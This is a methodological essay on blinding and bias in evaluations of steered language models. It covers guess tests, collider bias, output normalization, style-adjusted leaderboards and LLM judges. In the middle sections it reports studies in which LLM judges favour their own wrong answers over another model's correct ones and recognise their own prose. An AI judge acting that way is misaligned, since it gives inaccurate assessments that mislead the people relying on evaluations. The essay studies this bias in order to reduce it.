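An invented example shows how serious this bias can be. Honest answers score 8 and evasive ones score 4, whatever raters believe about their source, so *L* is zero. Steering increases honesty, with 80 of the 100 steered answers honest, compared with 40 of the 100 untouched ones. Raters guess "steered" whenever an answer is honest.

| Answers compared | Steered average | Untouched average | Gap |
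|---|---|---|---|
| All | 7.2 | 5.6 | 1.6 |
| Raters guessed right | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Raters guessed wrong | 4 | 8 | −4 |
| Raters guessed "steered" | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Raters guessed "untouched" | 4 | 4 | 0 |

Only the first row gives the true effect. Splitting the answers by whether the guess was right produces a large gap in favour of steering among the "unblinded" answers and no such gap among the "blinded" ones. This pattern resembles the one in the back-pain trial, even though belief did not affect any rating. Comparing answers that received the same guess removes the real effect entirely, because the guess is just another measure of honesty.

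The formula for bias fails in the same way if the team takes *L* from these ratings. Answers that raters guessed to be steered scored 4 points higher than the rest, so *L* would be 4. The Simple index is 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. Multiplying *L* by the index gives a supposed bias of 1.6 points, the same size as the real effect. A label experiment would have shown that *L* was zero, so there was no bias to remove.

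Grouping by guess can also create an effect where none exists. Suppose each condition has 100 answers, half honest and half evasive, and honest answers score 8 for honesty while evasive ones score 4. Steering doesn't change this, but it makes half of the honest answers and half of the evasive ones repetitive. Raters guess "steered" if an answer is honest or repetitive. The unsteered answers that raters guess are steered are all honest, so they average 8. The steered answers with the same guess include 50 honest ones and 25 that are evasive but repetitive, so they average 6.7. Steering therefore seems to reduce honesty, although it had no effect on honesty. Statisticians call this *collider bias*, in which two unrelated causes of a guess become linked among the cases that share that guess.

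This is also a reason to be cautious about a trial of vitamin C for colds that Webster and colleagues use to defend guess tests. The vitamin tasted sour and the placebo sweet, and the apparent benefit disappeared among patients who had remained blinded. The difference in taste is good evidence that the blind was poor, but the lack of benefit among blinded patients is weaker evidence that vitamin C doesn't work. Patients who recovered quickly may have been more likely to guess that they had taken the vitamin, which would have removed them from the blinded group.

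Random assignment can show how beliefs about condition affect results without sorting people by their guesses. *Evaluating blinding in trials of endometrial scratching* cites trials that randomly blinded only some participants and found larger treatment effects among the unblinded. A model evaluation can easily copy this design by giving the true labels to a random share of its raters and comparing the gap between conditions for raters with and without the labels. The main result should still be the comparison of all the blinded ratings, with any analysis by guess reported as exploratory.

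## Can the tells be removed or adjusted for?

A matched control leaves the tells in the text. Output normalization is meant to remove them before anyone rates the text, and statistical adjustment corrects the results afterwards.

Normalization can be light or heavy:

| Method | Tells it removes | What it may erase | What it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete names and formatting | Model names, stock openings, headings, bold type, unusual characters | Structure that helps readers, such as numbered steps | Almost nothing |
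| Fix length and template at generation | Most differences in length and layout | Detail, caveats and the model's usual way of answering | Differences in how well each model follows the instruction |
| Have one model rewrite every output | Many habits of wording, layout and punctuation | Tone, hedging, errors and repetition | The rewriter's own style and mistakes |
| Reduce each output to a list of claims | Nearly all features of the prose | Tone, hedging, reasoning and emphasis | Omitted or misread claims |

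### Deleting names and formatting

The lightest method removes tells with fixed rules. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026), a study of AI-text detectors, collected about 92,000 AI rewrites of scientific abstracts. The researchers deleted openings such as "Here is a rewritten version:", then removed HTML tags and replaced unusual characters with plain ones. Cleaning up the tags and characters changed 46.2% of the AI rewrites but only 17.1% of the human abstracts, so a rater who took any such oddity as a sign of AI would have had a Simple index of 0.29 from typography alone. Most people wouldn't notice a non-standard digit, but an LLM judge might. The researchers applied the same rules to every text; cleaning only one condition would have created a new difference.

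Formatting also affects ratings directly. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) gave five LLM judges pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one in markdown (formatting such as headings, bold type and lists). Bias, measured as the share of choices for markdown minus the share for plain prose, was 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, 0.40 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.10 for GPT-4o. Two people who judged 30 of the pairs chose markdown 57% of the time on average, while every LLM judge except GPT-4o chose it 73% to 97% of the time.

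Deleting markdown would therefore remove a large direct bias from most of these judges. It would do much less to hide which model wrote an answer, since classifiers could still identify models that wrote in plain text. If the study is meant to measure which answers serve readers best, deleting markdown could also remove a real benefit, because a numbered list of steps may be easier to follow.

Some evaluations now delete these traces automatically. *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (Koenitz, Barbara and Eladhari, 2026) evaluates AI tools for designing interactive stories. Its software removes traces of the model before Claude Sonnet 5 rates an output, and hides the model's identity in screenshots of generated games. The researchers had no simple way to remove the watermarks that music and video can carry, so for those they used a Gemini and a Qwen model as raters and automatically excluded each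 from rating its own family's work. Exclusion is safer because it works even if the rater recognises the output.

Sonnet 5 rated text by Claude models, including its own. The four highest scores on the main leaderboard, from 11.61 to 12.04 out of 15, went to Claude models, and Kimi K3 came next with 11.49. Claude models may be the best at these tasks, but a rater that favours Claude-like prose could produce the same top five. The best identifiers in the experiment by Desai and colleagues recognised Claude's prose without any names and usually mistook Kimi K3's for Claude's. Sonnet 5 was not among the models in that experiment, so it may not share this ability. A second rater from another model family would help to rule out such a bias.

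### Fixing the form at generation

A team can also ask every model to answer in the same style. In *A Consensus-Based Framework for Relative Preference Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Khan (2026) told five models to answer 25 prompts in plain text and encouraged them to be concise. Khan then removed identifying formatting and stylistic markers where possible, and each model ranked all five anonymous answers, including its own.

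Khan acknowledges that the common format may introduce its own bias by changing how models express their answers. A model that does best with long explanations may do badly under a length limit, and caveats are often the first thing cut when space is short. The results then measure how the models perform under this instruction, which may differ from how they perform in normal use.

A length instruction can itself create a tell if one condition follows it less well. Macocco and colleagues found that successful steering made models worse at following instructions. If a team asks for 100 words, the steered model may miss that length more often than the unsteered one, and raters could learn to recognise it that way.

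Even a little remaining self-recognition could matter in Khan's results. Claude came first with an average score of 3.49 on a scale from 1 to 5, and Grok came second with 3.38. Each model supplied one fifth of the scores in its own average. If a model always placed its own answer one position too high, its average would rise by 0.2, more than the gap between first and second place. Leaving out each model's score for itself would remove this advantage without any rewriting.

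### Rewriting every output

A rewriting model can change wording that no simple rule would catch. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) describes a strict version for short answers. The researchers collect a language model's natural response to a question, then prompt a model to express two candidate answers in the style of that response. They also give it a checklist, which includes whether the two texts are identical apart from the answer. If this works, a judge sees two texts that differ only in what they claim. This method suits a question such as whether 1 + 1 = 3, but it leaves raters nothing to assess in a study of tone or the quality of explanations.

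With longer texts, the rewriter has to decide what counts as style. In *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) used DeepSeek-V3 to rewrite research ideas in several styles, and two people checked whether the rewrites kept the scientific content. The paper reports results for 40 pairs of originals and rewrites per style. A simple paraphrase preserved the substance in 97.5% of pairs and the perceived quality in 95%. Those figures were 95% and 92.5% for a version without rhetorical packaging, and 87.5% and 82.5% for the most promotional style. So even a simple paraphrase sometimes changes how good an idea seems.

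Rewriting also introduces the rewriter's habits. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) found that language models made personal narratives more uniform across different models and prompts, though it left open whether readers would notice. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found a similar loss of variety in essays, and detailed instructions from an expert helped reduce it. A team normalizing text wants this uniformity, but it also weakens each writer's voice. If the study measures warmth or hedging, rewriting may remove the differences being measured along with the tell.

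The rewriter may also repair one condition more than the other. For example, it could turn a repetitive steered answer into a fluent one, which would hide both the steering artifact and a fault that real users would encounter. A rewriter from the same family as one of the models may change that model's text less than the others', so some difference in style could remain.

Reducing an answer to a list of claims removes more of the tells. Suppose a model writes "I may be wrong, but I think the bridge opened in 1932", and the list contains "The bridge opened in 1932". A rater can check the date but can't see that the model expressed uncertainty. Claim lists are therefore reasonable for measuring factual accuracy but unsuitable for measuring honesty. They also leave some tells in place. A long answer will usually produce more claims, and the choice of facts may still point to the model, since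 the classifier identified the source of well over half of one-paragraph summaries.

### When disguising the author backfires

Mahbub and Feng (2026), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, tested whether LLM judges would stop favouring their own answers if they could no longer recognise them. They found that a small edit to the answers reduced the bias, but a thorough rewrite increased it.

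Mahbub and Feng used 2,086 multiple-choice questions about stories and articles of roughly 4,200 words. Five models, from Llama 3.1 8B to DeepSeek-V3, each chose an option and gave a short reason. A judge then picked between two models' answers twice, with the order swapped the second time. Mahbub and Feng kept only pairs in which the judge's choice stayed the same and exactly one answer was right. A judge showed *harmful self-preference* when it picked its own wrong answer over another model's right one.

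The three larger models showed this bias most. DeepSeek-V3, for example, judged its own answer better in 73% of its comparisons, but that answer was better in 66%. In a separate test, the judges had to say which of two answers they had written. Among the cases where the judge's own answer was wrong, recognising it correlated with preferring it (a correlation of 0.63).

For the small edit, a model outside the experiment replaced two words in the judge's own answer with synonyms. Judges became worse at recognising their answers and more willing to pick the competitor's right one. Mahbub and Feng report the same pattern for four additional judges:

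| Judge | Picked the right answer over its own wrong one | Recognised its own answer |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 26.8% → 33.5% | 8.3% → 7.1% |
| Kimi K2 | 28.8% → 32.2% | 67.0% → 65.9% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 28.3% → 31.4% | 76.2% → 72.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 60.6% → 63.9% | 46.2% → 42.8% |

Mahbub and Feng checked whether the edit worked by making the judge's answer worse. They gave the same edited answers to judges that had written neither answer in the pair, and those judges changed their preferences much less. Thirty human annotators also compared 500 answers with their edited versions and found no difference in quality.

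However, recognition may not be the whole explanation. Mistral improved the most, but it rarely identified its own answer before the edit, and about as rarely afterward. The same doubt arises with programming problems, where a separate model restyled the judge's code without changing its output on the test cases. After the restyling, Llama 3.3 70B preferred GPT-3.5 Turbo's correct solution to its own wrong one 54.5% of the time, up from 22.7%, while its self-recognition hardly changed (13.6% to 14.3%). Judging by these percentages, there were probably only about 22 comparisons, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

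Looking only at cases where the judge was wrong also makes the method look better than it is, because anything that makes a judge favor its own answer less will help in those cases. When the researchers added the cases where the judge's own answer was right, overall accuracy rose for six of nine judges and fell for three. Llama 3.1 8B gained the most, at 5.35 percentage points. DeepSeek-V3, whose overconfidence had seemed to need the most correction, lost the most, at 2.80 points.

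For the thorough rewrite, the judge paraphrased the competitor's answer so that both answers looked like the judge's own. Self-recognition and harmful self-preference both increased, whereas recognition should have fallen to chance if style were the only cue.

Mahbub and Feng explain this by *shared belief*. A judge can favour an answer because it sounds familiar or because the judge agrees with its content. Once both answers sound alike, the judge picks the option it believes is correct, which is usually the one it chose earlier. It can use the same belief to work out which answer it wrote.

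Mahbub and Feng tested this by setting the two cues against each other. The judge wrote a reason for the competitor's option, and the competitor wrote one for the judge's option. The three stronger judges became more likely to pick the competitor's correct option when it came with their own explanation, so familiar prose could outweigh their original opinion. The two weaker judges kept their original wrong option more often when the competitor argued for it. The stronger judges may also have written more persuasive explanations, which the study did not control for.

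The paraphrasing result has another possible cause. The judge rewrote only the competitor's answer, which was the right one in the harmful cases, so anything lost in rewriting counted against the right answer. A judge that disagreed with the competitor's answer might also have restated it weakly. A fairer test of normalization would have an outside model paraphrase both answers.

If shared belief is the main cause, much of the self-preference that remains after paraphrasing is the kind of ordinary error that Roytburg and colleagues' baseline subtracts. Mahbub and Feng conclude that nobody can eliminate self-preference completely without separating a judge's decisions from its beliefs about what is correct. Paraphrasing can't separate them, but using a judge from another model family at least avoids having a model grade its own answers.

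### Testing the normalized outputs

These results show that a team can't assume a rewrite has hidden the source, even if the texts now look alike. Normalized outputs need their own guess test, in the exact form that raters will see. If the blinding index hasn't fallen, the rewriting has not improved the blinding enough to justify its drawbacks.

The team must also check that rewriting has not removed the behaviour under study. It could collect 50 pairs of answers in which one is clearly honest and the other evasive, normalize all 100 answers, and ask people to pick the more honest answer in each pair, both before and after normalization. If they choose correctly for 95% of the original pairs but only 75% of the normalized ones, the rewriter is removing some of what the study measures. Neither these people nor the rewriter should know which condition produced an answer.

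A rewrite can pass the guess test and still reduce the real effect by more than it reduces the bias. Suppose steering adds one point to honesty ratings, the Simple index is 0.4, and believing that an answer was steered adds 0.5 points. Leakage inflates the result by 0.2 points. A rewrite that lowers the index to 0.1 cuts this bias to 0.05 points. But if it also removes a quarter of the difference in honesty, it reduces the real effect by 0.25 points and the bias by only 0.15.

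### Telling the judge to ignore style

Warning the judge would be simpler than editing the text. Ji and colleagues tested this with 600 research ideas from conference papers, each with 15 versions. Some versions changed only the style, for example by adding grand claims or extra words, while others made the idea itself better or worse.

The style bias index is the average difference, ignoring its sign, between a judge's scores for a restyled idea and for a plain paraphrase. The substance rate is the share of pairs in which the judge scored the better idea higher. The adversarial rate is the same share when the weaker idea has the more impressive style. The table averages the results for four general-purpose judges over three settings, which differed in the background literature the judge received.

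| Method | Style bias (lower is better) | Substance rate | Adversarial rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 0.566 | 0.504 | 0.554 |
| General instruction to consider the influence of style | 0.581 | 0.551 | 0.571 |
| Specific warnings written by a strong language model | 0.999 | 0.560 | 0.853 |
| Specific warnings written by a model trained for the task | 0.501 | 0.759 | 0.899 |

The general instruction barely helped. The strong model's warnings made judges much better at rejecting weak ideas in impressive language, but also nearly doubled the effect of style on scores. Ji and colleagues interpret this as overcorrection, with judges penalizing the style they had previously rewarded. The trained model gave the best results, but most of its benefit came from better recognition of substance, and style bias fell by only about a tenth.

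Low style bias doesn't show that a rater can judge substance. OpenReviewer, a model trained to review papers, had a style bias of only 0.078 in one setting, but its substance and adversarial rates were both zero, apparently because it gave nearly everything the same score. Normalization can fail in the same way, since raters will also be perfectly consistent if a rewriter makes all the outputs equally bland.

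### Adding style to the ranking model

Statistical adjustment avoids changing the text. Leaderboards based on votes usually rely on the *Bradley–Terry model*, which gives each AI model a strength β and predicts the winner from the difference between two strengths. Adding a style term gives

logit P(A beats B) = β_A − β_B + γ × (style difference)

The logit of a probability *P* is the natural logarithm of *P*/(1 − *P*), so it is zero when both sides are equally likely to win. The coefficient γ measures how strongly voters favour a feature such as length.

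Suppose A wins 60% of its votes against B, which is a logit of 0.405. Without a style term, all of it counts as A's greater strength. But suppose A's answers are usually longer, with a length difference of 1 on the model's scale. If the length coefficient γ is 0.249, length accounts for 0.249 of the logit, which leaves 0.156 for strength. At equal length, A's expected share of the votes would be only 54%.

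Estimating γ requires the difference in length between the two answers to vary from vote to vote. If A's answers were always longer than B's by the same amount, votes between A and B wouldn't show whether voters preferred longer answers or preferred A for other reasons.

In 2024, LMSYS introduced an adjustment for style in Chatbot Arena. It covered answer length and the numbers of headers, lists and bold elements. It measured each difference as a share of the two answers' total, so 40 tokens against 20 counted as a much larger gap than 520 against 500. With all four features in the statistical model, length had by far the largest coefficient, at 0.249, and the others were between 0.019 and 0.031.

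Some well-known models moved a long way in the overall ranking:

| Model | Original rank | Adjusted for length | Adjusted for formatting | Adjusted for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

The top model, a version of GPT-4o, stayed first throughout. The announcement says Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially, but its overall rank did not change, and on difficult prompts it rose only from fourth to third. Claude 3 Opus gained two places from the length adjustment and eight from the formatting adjustment, even though length had the largest coefficient. A feature with a small coefficient can still move a model that differs greatly from its rivals on that feature. Longer answers also tend to contain more formatting, so formatting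 can act as a proxy for length when the statistical model has no length term.

Arena's site still carries *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, in which Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang list the same four features. They also say they expect to change the method, so the live leaderboard may now adjust for other features.

SEAL Showdown adjusts for response length, markdown, loading time and any advantage of the model the user was already chatting with, according to Scale AI's technical report of September 2025. Before adjustment, a response 2,000 tokens longer than its rival won 67% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. With all the style adjustments included, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from first place to fourth, Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from fifth to eighth, and GPT-5 Chat rose from second to first.

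Users tended to prefer the slower model, and Scale AI suggests that they may take a longer wait as a sign of more careful thought. Loading time could therefore be a tell even if the text contained none. In a study with live models, a team can avoid this by showing both answers only when both are complete.

### Does the adjustment change who wins?

In a newer study, *Correct Looks Better*, style made little difference to how models ranked. Remeli and Hardt (2026) used five benchmarks with known answers to compare a ranking based on an LLM judge's preferences with one based on accuracy. They ranked 10 to 27 models on each benchmark. The judge, GPT-OSS 20B, saw two answers to a question but was not given the correct answer.

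On four of the benchmarks, the preference and accuracy rankings ordered only 6% to 8.9% of model pairs differently. On the fifth, a test of factual knowledge on which the judge answered 4.9% of questions correctly, they differed on 20% of pairs. Remeli and Hardt then added the four Arena style features and a term for answers from the judge's own model family. This brought the preference ranking slightly closer to the accuracy ranking on some benchmarks and otherwise changed little.

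That is surprising, because in almost 58% of comparisons both answers were right or both were wrong, so correctness couldn't decide the winner. But some superficial cues correlated with accuracy. One was *echo*, where a model fails to stop after its final answer and repeats itself. Less accurate models did this more, so a judge that penalised echo tended to favour the more accurate model.

An experiment confirmed that echo affected the choice. When both answers were right or both were wrong, the judge o3 chose answer A 65% of the time. That fell to 29% when the researchers added repetition to A, and rose to 81% when they added it to B instead. When only one answer was right, the repetition had no clear effect. Steering also causes repetition, so a steered model could lose many votes because of it in a study where no answer is plainly wrong. Adjusting for length and formatting would not account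 for this.

The findings from Chatbot Arena and from Remeli and Hardt are compatible. Arena's voters were people who often asked open-ended questions, while Remeli and Hardt used an LLM judge and questions with definite answers. Remeli and Hardt also removed models whose accuracy was within one percentage point of another's. Small biases are most likely to change the order of models that close, but they report that this filtering had little effect on their results.

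Measured differences can also be wrong even when the ranking is stable. Remeli and Hardt note that bias may still affect absolute numbers. A study of one steered model and its untouched copy has only two models to rank, and usually has to measure how large the difference is. Style can also matter more when single outputs are judged, because its effect isn't averaged over many answers. When Ji and colleagues restyled their research ideas, different ideas took 15.9% of the places in a judge's top 30.

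### What style terms can't correct

A style term corrects for voters who like long answers, but not for voters who recognise a model and favour or punish it. Suppose voters always recognise A and their distrust lowers its logit by δ. The equation becomes

logit P(A beats B) = (β_A − δ) − β_B + γ × (style difference)

Because β_A and δ always appear together, no number of votes can separate them. The leaderboard will show A as weaker, and the style term will not correct this.

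If voters infer the source from length, γ may absorb some of the effect of their belief. But participants in *LLM or Human?* (2026), a study of research summaries, also sometimes inferred AI involvement from fluency, word choice or irregular structure. The leaderboards' style terms don't count any of these. Adding more terms would help with particular features, but terms for every habit that identifies A would eventually duplicate β_A.

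Adjustment can also remove real merit. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning question, where a step-by-step explanation makes an answer both longer and better. The regression includes length but not the quality of the explanation, so its estimate of the effect of length absorbs some of the explanation's value. The length adjustment in the orthodontic study has the same problem.

Soumik's experiments show how to separate a preference for padding from a preference for fuller answers. In some pairs, one answer was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long. In others, the shorter answer had been cut off. All five judges preferred the complete answer to the truncated one at least 88% of the time, but they disagreed about the expanded versions. Llama 3.3 70B had a bias of 0.44 towards the longer answer, GPT-4o was almost neutral at −0.04, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred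 the shorter one, at −0.12. A correction estimated from Llama's choices would therefore be wrong for Claude.

A team can use padded copies in the same way to estimate γ for its own raters. Because the team adds the padding itself, any change in the ratings comes from the extra words, not better content. It would then subtract only the effect of padding, so an answer that was longer because it said more would keep the credit for its extra content.

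Adjustment is riskiest when the treatment changes the feature being adjusted for. For example, honesty steering might work partly by making a model drop flattery and filler, which would also shorten its answers. Comparing answers of equal length would then remove part of the effect the team wants to measure. If nearly all the steered answers are shorter than nearly all the unsteered ones, the adjusted figure also depends on a guess about answers that neither model wrote. Such a study should keep the unadjusted difference as its main result and report the adjusted one beside it to show how much of the difference depends on length.
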